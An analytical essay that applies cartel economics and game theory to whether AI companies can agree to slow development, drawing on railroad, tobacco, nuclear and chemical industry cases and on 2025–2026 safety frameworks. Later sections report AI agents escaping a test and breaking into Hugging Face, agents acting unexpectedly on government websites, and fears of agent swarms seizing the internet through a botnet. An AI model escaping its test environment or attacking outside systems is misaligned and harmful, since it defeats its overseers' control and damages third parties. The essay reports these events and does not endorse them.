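The discount factor must be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. But in one sample of American cartels, 64 per cent of those with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 per cent of those with ten or fewer. Large cartels almost always had a trade association to organise them. Two or three firms may also be able to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, so the data may leave out the easiest cases of cooperation.

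New competitors are harder for a cartel to deal with than members who cheat, because they have promised nothing. American salt producers formed one cartel after another in the nineteenth century, and each collapsed within a year or two because others could easily start making salt. Some cartels respond by trying to drive outsiders from the market. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) argue that cartels whose members still compete with each other have the most reason to do this, since removing an outsider also makes secret cheating harder. They find support for this in European cases. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a similar problem with developers who had not signed the agreement.

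### The railroads' price wars

Between 1880 and 1886, three to five railroads carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast under a legal cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. It set an official freight rate and gave each railroad a share of the traffic. According to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013), a trade journal and the *Chicago Tribune* published weekly reports on the cartel. These reports made the traffic fairly easy to follow, but a railroad could still give its customers secret discounts.

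A railroad that had a bad week therefore couldn't tell whether its rivals were undercutting it or merchants had less grain to send. If the railroads overlooked every bad week, any of them could cut its rates and let the others blame the market. If they answered bad weeks with a spell of low prices, secret discounts would no longer pay, but they would sometimes fight a price war when nobody had cheated. Edward Green and Robert Porter published this theory in 1984.

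Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, had already used the weekly data to test whether the railroads switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether changes in demand and costs could explain the movements in rates. He concluded that they switched. The next table compares the weeks of cooperation in reports from the time with those Porter inferred from prices and traffic.

| Year | Weeks in data | Cooperative, from reports | Cooperative, from Porter's model |
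|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |

The railroads therefore cooperated in 62 or 75 per cent of weeks, depending on the method. Mariuzzo and Walsh re-estimated Porter's model and found that freight rates were about 44 per cent higher in cooperative weeks if they took the dates of those weeks from the reports, and about 87 per cent higher if they estimated them with the model.

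Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for what set off the price wars. Signs of cheating, such as one railroad carrying an unusually large share of the traffic, explained little. Unexpected changes in demand explained more, as Green and Porter's theory predicts. Mariuzzo and Walsh likewise traced the breakdowns to New York grain prices that differed from what traders had expected.

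Temptation and distrust are hard to separate in the railroads' case. The railroads were able to cooperate for most of the period, so temptation alone did not cause the rate wars. But each railroad knew that the others could gain by cheating, so a fall in its traffic looked suspicious even when nobody had cheated. Better information about rates would probably have prevented some of the wars, even if the railroads' motives had stayed the same.

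Economists disagree about whether the Committee succeeded. In Green and Porter's theory, price wars are necessary to keep members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow rank the Committee as the least stable cartel in their case studies, and Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that it failed because the railroads could not stop cheating. Albert Fink, who ran the Committee, doubted in an 1876 letter that railroads could cooperate voluntarily and thought they might need government authority (quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*). The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 gave them only part of what he had in mind. It banned them from dividing traffic among themselves, but it also required them to publish their rates in advance, which made secret discounts riskier.

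Railroads in the South had their own cartel, which helped them coordinate a change of track width. Their tracks were wider than those in the North, so freight could not pass straight through. A railroad that narrowed its tracks alone would have cut itself off from its southern neighbours, which made the decision more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In 1886 the southern railroads converted 13,000 miles of track together. The Cato Institute calls this an unconventional benefit of collusion, though share prices at the time suggest that investors expected much of the gain to go to the railroads.

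### The cigarette advertising ban

In January 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Teachers of game theory often use the ban as an example of a government rescuing firms from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two cigarette companies each earn 100 if neither advertises. A campaign costs 20 and takes 30 from a rival that does not advertise. If only one company advertises, it earns 110 and its rival earns 70. If both advertise, each earns 80, and a ban raises that to 100.

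The evidence partly supports this story. *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior in the Cigarette Industry* (Gallet, 1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes but increased competition between companies before the ban. The companies also kept advertising until the final day, when Philip Morris spent $1.25 million on television commercials, according to Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*.

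However, the companies had another reason to want the ban. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* explains that from 1968 to 1970 broadcasters had to show one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements. The anti-smoking advertisements had reduced cigarette sales by nearly 7 per cent by 1970, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, and the companies were ready to leave the air voluntarily if those advertisements stopped too. A company that left on its own would have removed only the anti-smoking advertisements required by its own advertising, and its rivals would have kept advertising.

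The ban largely ended both kinds of advertisement, and sales rose by 4.1 per cent between 1971 and 1973. The political scientist Gideon Doron argued in 1979 that the ban had served the industry's interests. It probably did, but this does not show how much of the companies' gain came from escaping their advertising contest and how much from silencing their critics.

The cigarette companies cut their spending on advertising and promotion only briefly. It fell from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to Federal Trade Commission figures. If nothing else had changed, this would have added $109 million to their profit before tax. But they moved money into magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending about $491 million, roughly as much as in 1970 after inflation. A rule that restricts only one form of competition may shift the effort to other forms.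 A limit on a single part of AI development, such as the size of training runs, would carry the same risk.

The companies gained, but their customers smoked more cigarettes, which harmed them. In this case, a government helped firms cooperate at the expense of people's health, at least at first.

### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them.

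Companies that share a fate in this way are still tempted to cut corners. Suppose a utility can save 10 by training its staff less, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost each of 50 utilities 500. The utility saves 10 and expects to lose 5, so it still gains by cutting the training. The other 49 together expect to lose 245, so they have a strong reason to inspect it and penalize it for carelessness, which is roughly what INPO let them do.

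Usually about every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team grades the plant, and at a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare. The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Since 1975, federal law has also required the owners of all the other large reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit was at first $5 million for each reactor.

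Pressure from other utilities was not always enough. INPO inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's top executives soon left. The regulator's power to close a plant gave the board a reason to take INPO seriously.

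American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two each in 1990. INPO cannot take all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the utilities improved their equipment. But INPO is still among the most respected examples of industry self-regulation.

Unlike most rivals, the utilities generally had local monopolies in the 1980s, so a utility that shared its safety methods did not lose customers to another. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that competed to sell power. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these reactors did not get worse and improved on some measures. This suggests that competition need not undo an inspection system that already works, but it does not show that competitors could have built one.

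### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required its members to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and handling chemicals safely.

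In its early years the programme relied largely on companies' reports of their own progress. It did not require independent inspections, and the association did not expel members for failing to meet the codes. A company could therefore share in the programme's good reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other American chemical companies over about a decade. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

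Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. The programme might also have led non-members to improve, which would hide some of its effect. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that a public promise is enough. The association later required independent certification.

Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor its work and impose serious penalties, whereas Responsible Care had no such backing.

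### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Number of firms | Could others see cheating? | Shared loss | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Executive Committee | 3 to 5 | Traffic yes, discounts no | Price wars | None |
| Cigarette ban | A handful of large companies | Yes, on air | Advertising costs and anti-smoking advertisements | Federal law |
| INPO | Several dozen | Yes, through inspections | An accident could close every plant | Regulator and insurer |
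| Responsible Care | More than 100 | Mostly no | Damage to the industry's reputation | None in early years |

Having few firms was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Railroads had only a few rivals to watch and still fought repeated price wars, while several dozen nuclear utilities kept inspecting one another. The risk of a shared loss was not sufficient either. Chemical companies had good reason to fear another Bhopal, but this did not secure cooperation among them. It also matters who bears the loss. A reactor accident could shut down the entire nuclear industry, while ordinary chemical pollution mostly harmed people living near the plant and cost other companies little.

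Inspection reassured careful utilities that others were not cutting corners, which is most useful in a stag hunt. Penalties made cutting corners less profitable, which is what is needed in a prisoner's dilemma. INPO had both, so its success does not show which game the utilities were in. Responsible Care had neither, and its results fit a prisoner's dilemma in which many companies took the credit without bearing the cost.

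Four cases cannot settle which condition matters most, especially when they differ in many other ways. Some industries also avoid the problem without any agreement between firms. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which benefit from launching early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They think those pressures are weaker for AI companies.

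### The missing cases

Researchers can study only the agreements that somebody has discovered or recorded, and the cartels that authorities miss may be the best organised. Most of the estimates collected in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the share of cartels that authorities find between 10 and 33 per cent.

Detection can also make the typical cartel look more durable than it is. Suppose half of all cartels last one year and half last nine, so the average is five. If each year of operation carries a 5 per cent chance of leaving evidence that later comes to light, investigators will learn of 5 per cent of the short cartels and 37 per cent of the long ones. The known cartels will have lasted eight years on average. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

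The record of safety agreements has a more serious gap, which is that it leaves out agreements nobody attempted. INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters that frightened a whole industry, so they are weak evidence about whether rivals can agree on restraint before a disaster. Companies that expected to be cheated may never have proposed an agreement, and companies in a deadlock had no reason to. The two cases would look the same from outside, because the rivals would be competing and there would be no broken agreement to study.

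## What AI companies' rules and statements reveal about pressure and distrust

AI companies have written a lot about why they compete. Some of their published rules for handling dangerous models mention rivals, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of its founders' early emails public. In 2026, OpenAI also showed how much it would slow down on its own.

Journalists and analysts often describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. This implies only that R > P > S, which is also true of a stag hunt. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other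 would not take advantage". Martin calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but a company that would slow down once it had that assurance is in a stag hunt.

### Distrust of a rival's character

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they too worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they objected to a structure that could give Musk control of OpenAI.

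These emails are about what a rival would do with AGI, rather than whether it would keep a promise to slow down. The standard game doesn't represent a rival's character separately, but that character can affect the payoffs. In the RAND model, with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 25, the value of speed is 16 and the game is a stag hunt. If a player thinks a world run by this rival would be terrible, so that B is −60, the value of speed rises to 32, which is more than c. The payoffs become T = 27, R = 20, P = −5 and S = −37, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

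A player that distrusts a rival's aims is tempted to race even if it is certain that the rival is holding back, because the rival might still win a slow race. This temptation makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors could check the rival's pace, but not what its leaders would do with their power. Only a complete halt would avoid the problem, because nobody would win.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. He has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason, and has said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy people with sincere motives. The founders had worked at OpenAI, some for years, so if they distrusted its leaders, more openness might not have reassured them.

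People with such beliefs can see starting another company as a safety measure. Suppose they think the existing developer would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it were first, that their own company would have a 10 per cent chance, and that each is equally likely to be first. Entering the race then lowers the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent. But if competition makes both companies less careful and adds ten points to each figure, the chance is 30 per cent again.

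OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a way out of the race. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. The promise depended on the rival's character as well as its conduct, and left OpenAI to judge both.

### Rules that refer to rivals

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons, and the safeguards required for each. All three companies now consider what other developers do.

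In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For any such change, the *Preparedness Framework* itself requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. OpenAI must also "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

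The last condition keeps two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, since neither may go below the other. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken theirs. If the weakest developer's safeguards fell from 6 to 2 on a scale of ten, a company at 8 could go down to just above 2, provided it judged that this would add little to the overall risk. It might well reach that judgment, because people could already get similar help from the weakest developer's model.

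Google writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In February 2025, it also warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.1, from April 2026, no longer includes that warning beside the statement, but rivals still affect Google's decisions. When Google decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it may consider that similar public models have few safeguards, so its own would add little risk. It may also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to remain stricter than the other developer.

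Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). Version 3.0 of the policy removed this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

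In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company blames "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic therefore publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming what a rival has done. Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing its promise, by contrast, was what it expected rivals to do, which is a clear example of fear.

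Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word. If Karnofsky is right, the promise to pause was conditional from the start, and rivals had less reason to rely on it than its wording suggested.

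Other changes had nothing to do with rivals. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its next level of safeguards, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic says the risks did not warrant protection against such insiders. The timing suggests that the difficulty of meeting the old standard may also have influenced the decision.

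Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

| Company and date of rule | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the other developer's |
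| Google, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Google may count the added risk of its own release as low |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic will delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Anthropic will delay as needed until it at least matches their precautions |

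Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead comes closest to a promise not to exploit a slower rival. But Anthropic would only have to be as cautious as its lead allows, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The other promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of this. The more competitors there are, the less likely it is that all of them are careful. If a competitor is close behind and Anthropic cannot tell how careful that competitor is, neither promise requires a delay, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider one.

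Anthropic has made it harder for itself to justify its decisions by pointing to rivals. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, and it goes ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve, though both are part of the company's own governance.

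### Cutting tests and holding back models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to look for dangers in new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People who knew about the tests blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that safety reviews had become much shorter. That month OpenAI wrote that it was building automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence" of improvements. Automated tests can do more in a day than people can, so shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. But OpenAI was fitting its tests to the speed of development, whether it chose that speed because it was tempted to get ahead or because it feared falling behind.

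Evidence about staffing is less clear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic is a better test of motives because it once held back a product while it was ahead. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A player in a stag hunt might behave this way, cooperating at first and defecting once the other player does. But Anthropic was then a small company with much less revenue to lose, so the episode may not predict what it would do now.

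A company can also hold back a release without slowing development. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The public was safer without access to such a model, but a delayed release can hide continued progress, and hidden progress makes cheating profitable in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

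### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many uses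 of Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Altman thought the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but he did not make the pause depend on rivals, writing that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026).

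These pauses count against the idea that racing at full speed is always a company's best move, but they do not show that OpenAI would give up a large advantage for the common good. The breach exposed it to lawsuits, regulation and a loss of trust, so improving its security was partly in its own interest. Its framework also required safeguards while it developed any Critical AI model. In the same model of the race, a firm likewise gains by slowing down for a while when the hazard is high enough, whatever its rival does.

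Continuous monitoring may slow a company more than a two-week pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models need to run. Suppose that percentage applied to all of a company's computing power, and that its supply doubled every six months, as Gan assumes. The company would be about seven weeks behind where it would have been without monitoring. A rival that skipped the monitoring would gain those seven weeks, which would matter in a close race but would be unlikely to decide one in which the leader is a year ahead.

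OpenAI's rules developed more slowly than its models. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and the announcement still linked to the 2025 update.

### Resignations

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Martin recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the warning but stayed. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

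Resigning from such a company usually means giving up a great deal of money, so it is good evidence that the person is sincere. It is weaker evidence about why the company races, since a researcher may know little about how its leaders would respond to a rival's restraint. Resignations can also shift the average view within a company without anyone changing their mind. For example, if six members of a team put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and six others put it at 10 per cent, the average is 20 per cent. If three of the more worried people leave, it falls to about 17 per cent.

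### Reasons to race without distrusting a promise

A company may believe that the world will be safer if it wins. Anthropic argues that if a responsible developer stopped development, it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. This could be true of one company, but if three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. The belief also suits their commercial interests, so it is hard to know how much the belief itself influences them. Like distrust of a rival's character, it makes a company more tempted to race, even against a rival that has slowed down.

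Profit is a simpler explanation. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. If these companies were in a prisoner's dilemma over profits, investors should have welcomed joint restraint, as they would welcome an agreement between two firms to stop cutting prices. The fall suggests investors expected less profit if everyone slowed down, which would make the contest over profits a deadlock. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet on the stock market, and chipmakers could lose sales in a slowdown even if AI developers gained. The news may also have made investors more worried about the dangers of AI.

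Some leaders may simply think the risk is low. Their warnings make this harder to believe about AGI in general, but a company can fear future models and still think its next one is safe enough. It might then keep developing AI while sincerely intending to stop later, but its rivals would see only that it was still racing.

Anthropic's more hopeful explanation is that a company at the frontier can make its competitors more careful, which it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first one, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments also deserve some of the credit, because at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks.

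But companies may also copy one another's exceptions. Google tied its precautions to its rivals' in February 2025, OpenAI added its clause in April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards applies only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and does not necessarily require a delay. A race to the top may therefore lead companies to adopt low-cost precautions more readily than pauses.

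### The price of a promise

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI (Musk's AI company) agreed within a day. Many employees had already signed a petition that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the companies' inability to slow down alone. An executive who says "we would stop if they did" may be sincere, but gives up nothing by saying so. The statement may persuade rivals to slow down, and even if it doesn't, it makes the speaker look responsible and puts the blame on everyone else.

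Suppose that half of all companies are sincere, meaning that they would stop if their rivals did. If every sincere company says it would stop, and nine out of ten insincere ones say the same, the statement raises the chance that a company is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of sincere companies would let outside inspectors monitor their training, but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would. If a company admits the inspectors, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why evidence is useful only when insincere companies are much less likely than sincere ones to provide it.

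The condition in the promise also protects the speaker, because "they" may include every serious developer in the world, and the speaker usually decides whether they have stopped. A written rule is somewhat harder to break, because employees and the public can compare it with what the company does. California also requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law lets a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons, and a $1 million fine is very little to a company worth $1 trillion.

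## Attempts at cooperation between AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI companies first cooperated on things that did not slow them down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and flaws in their models. A company that finds a new way to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice loses little by warning its rivals, and it would like them to do the same. This is close to a harmony game, in which each player does best by cooperating, at least for flaws that do not reveal how a company builds its models.

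### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved without them. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

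Each company let a competitor publish its weaknesses, which is some evidence of good faith. But the tests covered models that customers were already using, so they revealed nothing about what either company was still training. A company could take the results as a sign that its rival was careful, but not that its rival was going slowly.

Meanwhile, the two companies kept competing. In early August, after the tests but before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. WIRED reported that Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

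### From a pause to pacing

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to explicitly call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Four months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone if its safety measures fell behind, and it would now stop only if others did too. A company would want such a mechanism in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so the call, if sincere, is evidence only against a deadlock, in which companies would rather race than pause together.

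In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed it, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, which suggests that the company's leaders were content for their employees to ask for limits and that the petition was not purely a staff revolt.

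In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

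His proposal would let companies continue training, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

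His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
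3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for other companies. Letting evaluators in is better evidence of its sincerity than a statement would be. This can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but it gives Anthropic no assurance about OpenAI. Anthropic's example might persuade OpenAI to follow if OpenAI would slow down alongside a rival it trusted. But if OpenAI has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, proof that Anthropic is going slowly only gives it an opportunity to get ahead.

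Rivals would also need to know what the evaluators find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down when firms hide their progress for too long, and an evaluator that reports only to the company it inspects doesn't help rivals learn of that progress any sooner.

Under the plan, a company may go ahead if its model is judged safe enough. A fixed limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it might hold back a safe model or let a dangerous one through. With a safety test, two honest evaluators could disagree, and a company could suspect that its rival had found a more lenient evaluator.

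Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Altman had already said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI paused training on 25 September in response to its own agents' behaviour, not as part of an agreement with a rival.

Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Executives who believe this see little use in an indefinite pause, but they may still want a delay long enough to put safeguards in place.

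### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models deprives customers of better products, much as price-fixing deprives them of lower prices.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

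Authorities have also acted against rivals for holding back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Both delays harmed the public. AI companies would say they were delaying a danger, but under the 1978 ruling that would not justify an agreement that unreasonably reduced competition.

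The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right about different kinds of work. Companies can compare safety tests, report incidents and admit inspectors without agreeing on release dates. A shared limit on development speed carries the greatest legal risk, but it would also do the most to change the prisoner's dilemma.

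On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, so similar statements alone may not be enough. But private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $20 each, the companies could owe $3 billion. Even a small chance of losing such a case gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise leaders against publicly supporting a slowdown.

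That is especially unhelpful in a stag hunt, where the obvious remedy is for one company to tell the rest, "We will if you will." But such an offer between competitors can be evidence of a conspiracy. The US Federal Trade Commission has even brought cases against companies that proposed collusion to a rival that didn't agree to it.

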